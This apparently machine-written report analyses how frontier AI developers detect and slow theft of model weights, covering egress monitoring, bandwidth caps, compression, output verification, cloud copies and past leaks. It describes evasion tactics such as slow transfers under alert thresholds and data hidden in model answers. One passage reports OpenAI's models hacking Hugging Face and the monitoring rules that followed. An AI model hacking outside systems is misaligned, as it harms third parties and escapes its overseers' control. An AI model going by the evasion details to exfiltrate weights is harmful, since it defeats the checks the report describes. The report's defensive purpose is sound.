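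The same theft would be much less obvious in traffic measured at the edge of the data centre. A thousand such servers together send 1.7 TB of text a day, so the theft would only about double the total. Most of the defender's advantage in detecting it comes from measuring each server separately.

Research clusters, where developers train and test models, are harder to monitor by volume. Saving one checkpoint of a model of K3's size moves 34 TB by the earlier estimate, more than 20 times the size of its published weight file. Researchers also copy datasets and whole models between machines, so a transfer exactly the size of a set of weights could be routine. The destination is a better signal there, because nearly all of these transfers should end at storage the developer controls.

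#### What OpenAI says it restricts and monitors

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a policy that blocks outbound connections from its research environments by default. Machines can reach only outside services on an approved list, and private connections to some suppliers help keep the list short. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI protects unreleased weights by restricting outbound traffic, requiring several people to approve access, and using undisclosed detection measures. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks altogether.

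When a network blocks outbound connections by default, monitoring software no longer has to pick out one bad destination among thousands of ordinary ones, because any attempt to reach an unapproved address is suspicious. Attackers could still send data out through an approved service or a machine with an exemption.

OpenAI has since strengthened these boundaries. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company reconfigured its network so that one compromised workload cannot by itself open a route to the internet. The change suggests that the earlier restrictions had gaps, at least for some workloads.

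OpenAI also introduced a strict rule for alerts about its models' behaviour. A high-priority alert immediately pages security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore stops the activity, whereas at Capita the intruder's access continued until somebody acted.

The rule is aimed at misbehaving AI models, not human thieves, but it suggests how much a fast response could limit a theft of weights. At Change Healthcare's estimated 139 megabits per second, a thief would have copied 31 GB, or 2 percent of K3's file, by the 30-minute deadline. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief would have copied 14 percent. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief would have the whole file after 21 minutes.

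Such close monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by SecurityWeek. Much of that power goes to inspecting the models' internal activity, so monitoring network traffic alone should use far less.

#### What Anthropic says it monitors

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures intended to protect weights from attackers including criminal groups. The company logs security events centrally, analyses them automatically, raises alerts about unusual activity and monitors access to the weights. An employee who needs access must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Limiting access in this way reduces the number of legitimate events that could mask a theft.

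Anthropic also says that its controls on outbound bandwidth, which it called preliminary, can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. If they work as described, software can handle every step from recording the traffic to cutting the connection without waiting for an analyst.

Anthropic appears to devote a much larger share of its staff to security than Medibank did. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. According to the Australian Information Commissioner, Medibank's core IT security team had 13 people in a company of about 3,300, or 0.4 percent. The two companies probably counted somewhat differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

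#### What outsiders have checked

Outside auditors have reviewed Anthropic's early designs for these protections, and the company holds several security certifications that required audits. Independent specialists also simulate attacks on it. These checks are evidence that Anthropic has a serious security programme, but Anthropic does not say in its report how long a simulated theft ran before someone noticed, or how much data got out.

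Certifications are limited evidence that a company would notice a transfer in time. The British Library described its defences as extensive, accredited and stress-tested, although it had stopped meeting one government-backed standard in 2022 because of its older systems. A certificate can confirm that a company has monitoring and a procedure for handling alerts, but Capita had both when its data was stolen.

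In a more informative test, outsiders would try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights from several parts of the network, at different speeds, without warning the staff on duty. The developer could then publish how much of the file got out each time without revealing how its detection works.

### The chance of going unnoticed for many days

A simple formula shows why the length of a transfer matters. If *p* is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day, and the copy takes *T* days, then

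*chance of finishing unseen = (1 − p)^T*

A defender with mediocre monitoring can gain a great deal by making the theft take longer. With a 5 percent chance of detection per day, a thief who needs one day finishes undetected 95 percent of the time, while one who needs 30 days does so only 21 percent of the time. To catch 95 percent of thieves, the defender would need a 95 percent daily chance of detection if the theft takes one day, but only about 9.5 percent if it takes 30.

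The formula unrealistically assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day and that each day is independent of the others. A connection that nobody monitors today will probably go unmonitored tomorrow, and an analyst who has decided that an alert is harmless will probably dismiss the next one like it. Suppose that half of all networks have a 10 percent chance of detection per day and the other half have none. The average is still 5 percent, but a 30-day theft now succeeds 52 percent of the time, mostly in the networks with no chance of detection.

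The chance also depends on the thief's speed. Someone who spreads a one-day copy over 30 days sends only a thirtieth as much each day, which looks less unusual. If the daily chance of detection falls in the same proportion, from 5 percent to 0.17 percent, the slower theft is no riskier than the fast one:

| Assumption about detection | One-day theft succeeds | 30-day theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
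| 5 percent every day | 95 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent a day in half of networks, none in the rest | 95 percent | 52 percent |
| Chance proportional to the amount sent each day | 95 percent | 95 percent |

An alert with a fixed threshold could make slow copying safer still, because a thief who stayed below it would never set it off.

Slowing the transfer does not hide other signs of a theft. An unfamiliar destination can still be noticed at 1 megabit per second, and the thief's tools and stolen accounts have to stay active for longer. At Medibank, the alert that finally brought in investigators was unrelated to the volume of data and came after the thief had been active in the network for about seven weeks.

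## Capping outbound bandwidth

A bandwidth limit slows every transfer through the capped connection, including the ones that monitoring misses. It works however the intruder got in, whether with a stolen password or through an unpatched server.

The cap needed for a given delay is the file size divided by the delay. A developer would need a cap of 4.8 megabits per second to make a file the size of Kimi K3's take at least 30 days to copy, and about 0.4 megabits per second to make it take a year.

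| Minimum time to copy the file | Cap for 1.56 TB | Data allowed out per day | Cap for 10 TB | Data allowed out per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 144 megabits per second | 1.56 TB | 926 megabits per second | 10 TB |
| 30 days | 4.8 megabits per second | 52 GB | 31 megabits per second | 333 GB |
| 1 year | 0.4 megabits per second | 4.3 GB | 2.5 megabits per second | 27 GB |

These are very low speeds for an organisation. A single high-definition video stream uses about 5 megabits per second. The estimated rate in the Change Healthcare theft was 139 megabits per second, almost 30 times the 30-day cap. Larger files are easier to protect, since a 10 TB file takes 30 days to transfer even with a cap more than six times as high.

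A cap that protects weights gives ordinary documents much less protection. At 52 GB a day, attackers could have transferred the 86 GB they published from Medlab in under two days.

The developer can set the cap as a steady rate or as a daily allowance. At a steady 4.8 megabits per second, an engineer needs more than two hours to send a 5 GB file. A daily allowance of 52 GB also delays a thief by 30 days, but the engineer can send the file at full speed.

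The thief also has to share the capped connection. If ordinary work uses 47 GB of a 52 GB daily allowance, a thief who takes only the remaining 5 GB needs about ten months to copy the weights. One who takes more will hold up legitimate transfers, and somebody will probably investigate the delay.

Capping each server separately is not enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For K3's file, that is 156 MB per server. A server generating 5,000 tokens per second sends out that much text in a little over two hours anyway, so the cap has to apply to the total leaving all the servers.

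### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic called its limits on outbound bandwidth "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. Most of the other measures it described were established practice elsewhere, but it chose this one because model weights are so large. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. The limits are therefore meant to allow more time for monitoring to detect a theft.

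To set the limits, Anthropic staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's internal systems and how. Anthropic says this work improved its detection and response.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put bandwidth controls first in a list of ten notable protections for its weights. The entry, which no longer calls these controls preliminary, describes network-level restrictions that slow the copying of "multi-terabyte model weights" and make it easier to detect. The phrase is a rare official indication that Anthropic's weight files are at least as large as those of the biggest open models, but it does not give the size or precision of any particular model.

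The limits were still on the list in August 2026, according to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps.

None of these accounts includes a speed, so Anthropic's descriptions would fit a limit that delays a thief by an hour or by a month. Anthropic could make the claim much easier to assess by publishing the shortest time in which someone could copy its largest weight file out of its network. It could do this without revealing how it enforces the limit.

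Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, among others. It excludes from their scope state attackers that target it specifically and "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An extortion group that recruited such an insider would therefore be using a route that Anthropic does not claim to have secured. A bandwidth cap would still slow the theft if the insider sent the weights out over the network.

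Anthropic also argues, according to ai.rud.is, that stealing a model's weights becomes comparatively more attractive as the company closes off other ways of copying the model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers.

### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

RAND recommends hardware-enforced limits on output only from SL4 upwards, so Anthropic is using a form of an SL4 measure against SL3 attackers. However, Anthropic describes its limits as network-level and does not mention special hardware. An intruder who takes over the software that sets a limit may be able to raise it, but cannot remotely speed up a device that is physically incapable of sending data any faster.

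The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the draft this does not mean they endorse all of it.

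The draft proposes an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in protected areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training the model or generating its answers, takes place inside an enclave. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for the connection has to leave on encrypted drives.

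Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a bandwidth cap could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange updates to the weights. One 16-bit update for each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would total 5.6 TB, which would take about 108 days to send at 4.8 megabits per second. The draft tentatively suggests that, for some kinds of training, the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

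The task force tells each organisation to choose a speed limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and does not recommend a particular speed. This guidance is in *Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the standard that covers bandwidth limits. The approach assumes that the weights are "substantially larger" than the output that has to leave the enclave. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls.

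In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. But in an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and that it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

### Whether weights are larger than legitimate output

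A cap cannot be lower than the legitimate output without disrupting the service. The longest delay that a cap can guarantee is therefore roughly

*size of the weight file ÷ legitimate output per day*

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues write that traffic in and out of an AI company's data centres often totals hundreds of gigabytes a day. Their source is RAND's 2024 report, so the largest services may well send more now. At about 4 bytes per token, 400 GB would be 100 billion tokens. K3's file is about four times that size, so if all 400 GB were outgoing text, a daily cap that allowed that traffic would delay a thief by only about four days.

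The delay varies enormously with the use of the model:

| Use | Legitimate output per day | Longest guaranteed delay for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, each receiving a million tokens | 4 GB | 390 days |
| 10,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens per second | 173 GB | 9 days |
| The same agents, if nine tenths of their text stays inside | 17 GB | 90 days |
| Service with 400 GB of outgoing text | 400 GB | 4 days |
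| Service with 1,000 servers, each writing 5,000 tokens per second | 1.7 TB | 22 hours |

Apart from the 400 GB, these workloads are assumed, not measured. A strict cap suits a research cluster better than a popular service because researchers can do most of their work inside the protected area and take out only results, while a public service has to send its output to other people. A cap of 4.8 megabits per second can carry the plain text from only 30 of the servers in the last row.

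The assumption may be hard to satisfy even in research. The SL5 draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, where it predicts that models will be worth more for internal work than for serving customers. But automated research could involve thousands of agents writing code and planning experiments around the clock. In the task force's design, those experiments run outside the weight enclave, so the agents' instructions have to cross the capped connection.

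*Prevent Exfiltration* suggests ways to reduce this traffic. Models often write long reasoning before they answer, and the developer can delete it before the answer leaves the enclave. The most capable model can also send out only a general plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The table's third row shows how much these measures could reduce traffic if nine tenths of the agents' text is reasoning or other material that can stay inside.

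Images, audio and video make a low cap much harder to maintain. A 1 MB image takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens of text. Speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second is about 300 times the size of its transcript. At 5 megabits per second, 250,000 ten-second video clips total 1.56 TB, so a service that delivered that many clips a day would send out as much data daily as K3's weight file contains.

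The developer could generate some of this output outside the cap. For example, the protected model could send a spoken answer as text, and a separate speech program outside the cap could read it aloud. This works only if the speech program is not itself worth protecting. A company whose most valuable model generates video directly has fewer options.

### Compressing legitimate text

A developer can also lower the cap by compressing text before it leaves the protected area. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how far text can be compressed. Their methods require a computer outside that area to restore or complete each answer before the user sees it.

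Ordinary compression software such as gzip looks for repeated strings and reduces most text to about a third of its size. Software that uses a language model can compress text further because the model predicts each next token, and the software gives shorter codes to the tokens the model rates as more likely. The receiving computer runs the same model, so it can decode the tokens and recover the text exactly.

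Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tried this on real conversations between people and chatbots, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the predictor. The method reduced the text to 18 percent of their baseline. They then adapted copies of the model to topics such as programming or creative writing, and had a program choose a copy for each conversation based only on the user's question. This lowered the figure to 10 percent.

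The baseline for this model is about 15 bits per token, so 10 percent of that is about 1.5 bits. Plain text at 4 bytes per token takes 32 bits per token, so the total reduction is about 21-fold.

They also tested two methods that change the answer:

- The model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, this left 3.4 to 3.9 percent of the baseline. Choosing the most compressible answers had little effect on accuracy, but the team did not test whether they were as clear or useful for teaching.
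- A weak model outside the protected area drafts an answer and checks it by asking a strong model inside ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten replies have to leave, at one bit each.

If the cap equals the compressed output, the service with 1,000 servers could guarantee these delays:

| Form in which the text leaves | Output per day | Longest guaranteed delay for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1.7 TB | 22 hours |
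| Ordinary compression to a third | 0.6 TB | 3 days |
| Compression with a general language model | 150 GB | 11 days |
| Compression with models adapted to the topic | 80 GB | 19 days |
| Compressed short rewrites | 30 GB | About 50 days |
| Ten yes-or-no replies per answer | 0.5 to 3.3 GB | More than a year |

Ten yes-or-no replies are a poor substitute for the strong model's own answer. The tests used Anthropic's Haiku as the weak model and Opus as the strong one. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku corrected 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

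Much of that improvement did not come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own ten questions as a control, it corrected 19 percent of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent. Opus could also see the correct solution in the main experiments, which it could not do for a real user's question. A developer might accept such restrictions for a model it considered too dangerous to release, but customers paying for Opus would get something much closer to Haiku.

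Exact compression suits a public service better because users receive the same text as before. Its main practical problem is that the sender and receiver must calculate identical probabilities. Small rounding differences can make the receiver decode one token wrongly, and every later token depends on that one. Running an extra model on both sides also takes computing power.

### Recomputing answers to check them

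An intruder who controls an inference server could try to hide stolen data in the answers it sends to users. The service has to send those answers, so neither a list of approved destinations nor a bandwidth cap would fully stop this. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose limiting it by checking that the model actually produced the answers.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then uses random numbers to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. The check has three steps:

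1. The server that passes messages to and from users logs each question, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers.
3. Software flags any token that the genuine model would have been very unlikely to choose, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies.

The two answers may differ slightly even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers differently depending on, for example, how many requests they handle at once, and this can change the result of a close choice between two tokens. The researchers estimate how likely each difference is to have an innocent cause. To avoid the risk of being caught, an intruder must then hide data only within these small, innocent-looking differences.

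Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. A model normally has to write one token at a time, but the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together.

#### Results and error rates

The paper reports tests on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. For the largest, the method cut the information an intruder could extract undetected to less than 0.5 percent of the previous amount, slowing theft at least 200-fold.

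The researchers apply this to a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of daily traffic. Without checks, an intruder who could use all of that traffic would need about one day to copy the weights. With checks, only 5 GB a day could leave unnoticed, so the theft would take more than 200 days. The paper writes the traffic as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but the one-day figure is correct only for gigabytes.

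The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract says less than 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the introduction says 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. The difference would matter because the software judges individual tokens, and a service with 1,000 servers generates about 430 billion of them a day. If the service checked 1 percent of those tokens, it would get about 430,000 false flags a day at the lower rate and 43 million at the higher one. Staff could not review the flags individually at either rate. The paper suggests combining the results over whole answers, users or periods of time, so that only unusual patterns raise an alert.

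Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. The method may work as well on models of that size, but the experiments do not show it.

#### What the defender has to trust

The guarantee allows for a powerful intruder, who may control the inference server completely and choose what questions an accomplice sends to it. In return, it requires several other parts of the system to be secure:

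- The verification server is uncompromised.
- Nobody can alter the logs without leaving evidence.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- Every outgoing answer corresponds to a logged question.
- The weights have no other way out, whether through a different network connection, a stolen storage device or a developer's laptop.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Verification secures only the channel that carries answers, so the developer still needs to block or cap every other connection.

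Verification is also aimed at attackers more sophisticated than most extortion groups. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. The criminals in the known thefts did not need to hide data in legitimate messages, because their victims failed to stop large, direct transfers. For a developer worried mainly about extortion groups, closing direct routes is more urgent than verification.

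By October 2026, Anthropic had a working prototype of this idea, which tests whether answers from its live service were generated by a particular set of weights. It had also begun adding digital signatures to all internal token traffic, and these caught one rare, harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company originally wanted to detect attackers who modify a model after training, either to sabotage its work or to use it for their own purposes. The goal was not to prevent weight theft, but the same comparison can reveal either problem because both make the output differ from what the genuine model would have produced.

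### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide weight thefts into three groups by how long they take:

- A fast theft ends before people can respond. Taking a small part of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at once would be an example.
- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so staff have time to detect and stop it.
- A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

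Only automatic defences can help against a fast theft. A cap on outbound bandwidth can slow the theft enough for the developer to respond, but the developer still has to notice the thief. An even slower theft can take so long that the delay protects the developer even if nobody notices it.

How much a bandwidth cap has to slow a theft depends on how quickly models go out of date. Moonshot replaced K3 after about 100 days, so a thief who needed 200 days would finish long after a better model was available. But K3 still had value after its successor came out, and a dangerous ability in an older model remains dangerous. An extortion group would also have to keep its access secret for months without earning anything from it, when it could be attacking easier victims.

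A thief who compresses the file shortens all these times in proportion. Brown and colleagues' roughly sixteenfold compression applies to a file at 16 bits per parameter. K3's file is already at 4 bits, so it could shrink about fourfold at most.

| Time for the full file | If the file is 4 times smaller | If the file is 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 30 days | 7.5 days | 45 hours |
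| 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |

Sixteenfold compression would turn a slow theft of 200 days into an intermediate one of 12.5 days. It would cut a 30-day theft to 45 hours, less than the 58 hours Capita took to act on its first alert. A one-day theft would be over in an hour and a half, probably before anyone had finished investigating the alert.

The developer can respond by lowering the cap by the same factor. Restoring the 30-day delay against a file 16 times smaller than K3's would require a cap of 0.3 megabits per second, which leaves room for the plain text of only about two servers. But if the developer also compresses legitimate text about 21-fold, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues did, the same connection can carry the text of about 40 servers. The original cap of 4.8 megabits per second had room for the text of 30 servers without compression.

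The defender's compression is also lossless, while the thief's damages the model and requires expensive retraining to repair it. A service that mainly sends images and video would gain much less from compression, because those files are usually already compressed.

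## Copies of the weights outside the monitored network

A bandwidth cap or an egress alert works only on the connection where the developer has installed it. If another complete copy of the weights is stored behind a different connection, only the defences at that location protect it.

Large services need many copies of the weights. Kimi K3's published file is too big for the memory of one server with eight H200 chips but fits in two, so a service with 1,000 such servers could hold about 500 complete copies. If the developer rents the servers from cloud companies, those copies sit in buildings that other companies own and run.

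### Snowflake: data that never crossed the victims' networks

In the 2024 Snowflake thefts, criminals used stolen passwords to download data directly from Snowflake's servers, so the customers' firewalls had nothing to record. A cap on the customers' office connections would not have slowed the theft.

The passwords came from malware on computers that Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, which reports an investigation by the security company Mandiant. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) adds that there were few safeguards against the use of a stolen password. Customers had not required a second proof of identity, replaced old passwords, or restricted where logins could come from.

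Snowflake and its customers each had part of the information needed to notice the thefts. Snowflake gives customers a log of the logins and queries on their accounts, so a customer who was reading it could have spotted an intruder. Snowflake could see activity across all accounts, including any single source logging in to many unrelated companies. But large downloads with valid passwords are normal at a company that stores data for analysis, and Snowflake did not know which of a customer's employees should be downloading what.

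Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft* dates the discovery of the campaign to April 2024, when someone traced stolen records to one customer's Snowflake account. The customer called in investigators after receiving a warning, but the records had already been stolen.

In October 2024, Snowflake began requiring a second proof of identity from anyone logging in to a newly created account with a password, and that December it announced that it would phase out password-only logins. A stolen password is no longer enough to open an account covered by these rules. However, the data still leaves from Snowflake's servers, so a customer monitoring its own network still can't see an intruder who gets past the stronger login.

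Stronger logins for people also do little to secure software that connects automatically, which usually proves its identity with a token, a stored digital key. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, described thieves who used tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool, to take data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The companies had given Drift access to their data, so a weakness at Drift's supplier exposed what they stored with Salesforce.

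### Where copies of weights could leave

A developer can face the same problem in at least four places:

| Where the copy is | Why the developer's network limits may miss a theft | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that serves the model | The data may leave through the cloud company's connections | Logins tied to approved devices and locations, two-person approval, encryption in memory |
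| An evaluation partner | The partner runs its own network | Testing on the developer's servers, with no copy handed over |
| A backup | Backup systems routinely move large volumes, often to another site | Encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere |
| A portable drive | The data does not cross a network | Two-person approval, machines that reject removable drives, physical searches |

#### Cloud companies

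In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic also offers a government version on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. The list shows where customers can use the models, not where the weights are stored, but it gives an idea of how many companies may be involved in storing them.

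Unlike a Snowflake login, which opened the data itself, a Claude customer's login only lets its holder send questions and read answers. To take the weights, a thief would need the access of someone who manages the storage or servers that hold them, and far fewer people have that access.

Several of Anthropic's controls address the weaknesses in the Snowflake case. Its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the login is valid. Privileged cloud users must reauthenticate every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen session. Other rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, so that new copies do not appear in unmonitored storage.

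Encryption protects a stored file well, but a server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with chips that keep data encrypted in memory and release the keys only to approved software. It aims to prevent even the machine's owner from reading the data. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a feasibility study of confidential computing for all its model development as a candidate long-shot security project. The two it had chosen by April were isolated networks and the verification of model outputs.

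Anthropic is also building its own data centres, which reduces its dependence on cloud partners but makes it responsible for the buildings. In October 2026, it added physical security at data centres to a set of improvements due by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). In the same update, it acknowledged that its prototypes of isolated environments had not focused on corresponding physical controls.

#### Evaluation partners and contractors

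Most outside testers need only to query a model, so the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and withdraw a tester's access at any time.

An incident in April 2026 shows what this arrangement protects. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. Fortune (2026) had reported that a few people in a private Discord chat, one of them an Anthropic contractor, were using Mythos. This was probably the same incident.

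Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the contractors, but the company could still shut them out because they had only a key to use the models, not a copy of the weights. If a partner had held the weight file and lost it, Anthropic could not have stopped whoever obtained it from using the model.

#### Backups

Ransomware that destroys AI models gives developers a good reason to keep backups out of reach of an intruder in the main network, but each backup is another complete copy to guard. Backups are easier to keep encrypted than the weights on inference servers because nobody needs to run a model from a backup. If the developer keeps the keys in a separate system and requires two people to release them, someone who steals the backup file can't use it.

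Old backups can also let a slow thief finish copying a version that the developer has already replaced.

#### Insiders and portable drives

A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB, enough for K3's 1.56 TB file. Copying the file at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 26 minutes, compared with 30 days over a 4.8-megabit-per-second connection. Size is therefore almost no obstacle to an insider who can connect a drive to a machine with access to the weights, and controls have to prevent insiders from being able to do that.

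Two-person approval prevents one dishonest employee or one stolen account from gaining access to the weights alone. It fails if both people collude or the second approves requests without checking them. Anthropic (2026) lists fake model weights among security plans first published in October 2024. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these decoys, so a single attempt can raise an alarm before any large transfer begins.

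Known insider thefts from AI companies have involved documents. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year, and a jury later convicted him. He did not need to move terabytes, so this case is little evidence of how well a company would protect its weights from an insider.

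### Two leaks through authorised recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to pass them on. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous message board 4chan.

At 16 bits per parameter, the four models together take up about 235 GB, roughly a seventh the size of K3's file. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but people who had already downloaded the torrent could keep sharing it. Within about two weeks of the announcement, hobbyists had a version of the smallest model running on laptops. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 4 GB.

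In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face in three versions of roughly 25 to 50 GB, each at a different precision. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's private models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, but he did not demand its removal.

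Egress monitoring at Meta and Mistral could not have prevented either leak, because the companies had sent the files to these recipients on purpose. A bandwidth cap at the recipient would have achieved little because the files were small. The cap that delays K3's file by 30 days would delay a 25 GB file by about 12 hours.

Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, which is hidden data that can show which recipient a file came from. Watermarks may deter customers from leaking a model, but they can't undo a leak. They are less useful against an extortion group that steals the file from a customer, because the watermark identifies the customer, who is also a victim.

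Meta had approved many researchers for access, and Mistral said its leaked model was old, so neither case was a theft of a closely guarded frontier model. The two leaks are better evidence of how quickly leaked weights spread than of how easily someone could get weights from a developer that shares them with nobody.

### Whether Anthropic's commitments cover its cloud partners

A public dispute over Anthropic's security policy shows how hard it can be to say who is responsible for copies of the weights held elsewhere. The dispute began in November 2025, when Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Claude would be available on Microsoft's cloud.

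The policy in force at the time promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" and organised cybercrime. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined by their access to systems that process model weights. A critic argued in an online post that Anthropic was breaking this policy:

1. The promise to resist corporate espionage made no exception for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
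2. Those companies' data centres ran Claude, so they held its weights.
3. A team with an executive's backing could get physical access to the machines.
4. Such a team could probably extract the weights, because ordinary data centres lacked the hardware protections that Anthropic itself had recommended.

The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6 percent. The critic mainly objected that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver.

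Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the same protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, but could not discuss particular partners. A second employee said the policy did not cover the scenario because a May 2025 change had widened the exclusion for insiders. On this reading, "insiders" could include people at partner companies.

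The critic objected that almost everyone took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The second employee then said he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to the systems. He thought the promise covered partner staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he was not sure of the details.

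That answer left a technical disagreement about step 4 unresolved. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware had often defeated such protections. Neither side had public evidence about the machines that run Claude.

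#### What changed in the policy

The second employee said he would push for a clearer policy, and Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. The new version no longer lists the controls that each level of protection requires. But Anthropic kept nearly the same definition of a sophisticated insider in its risk report that month and still promised protection against corporate espionage. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July does not settle whether a partner's staff count as insiders.

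The policy's changelog gives the reason for the May 2025 exclusion. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

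This reasoning applies better to a thief who keeps the model private than to one who publishes it. LLaMA reached the public through a single leak, and an extortion group's main threat would be to leak the stolen weights too. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it does not limit how many people could use the stolen copy once it is published.

The boundary between outsiders and insiders is blurred for a criminal group. The Snowflake thieves used other people's real accounts and did not recruit anyone. Anthropic includes cybercriminals among the attackers it defends against, so the promise has to cover a criminal who takes over the account of an engineer with access to the weights, whether that engineer works for Anthropic or a partner.

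### The public record of stolen weights

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model, by an extortion group or anyone else. The closest cases each lack something:

- In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its private image models soon appeared in a torrent. This was a real theft of closed weights, but not from a frontier developer.
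- In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.
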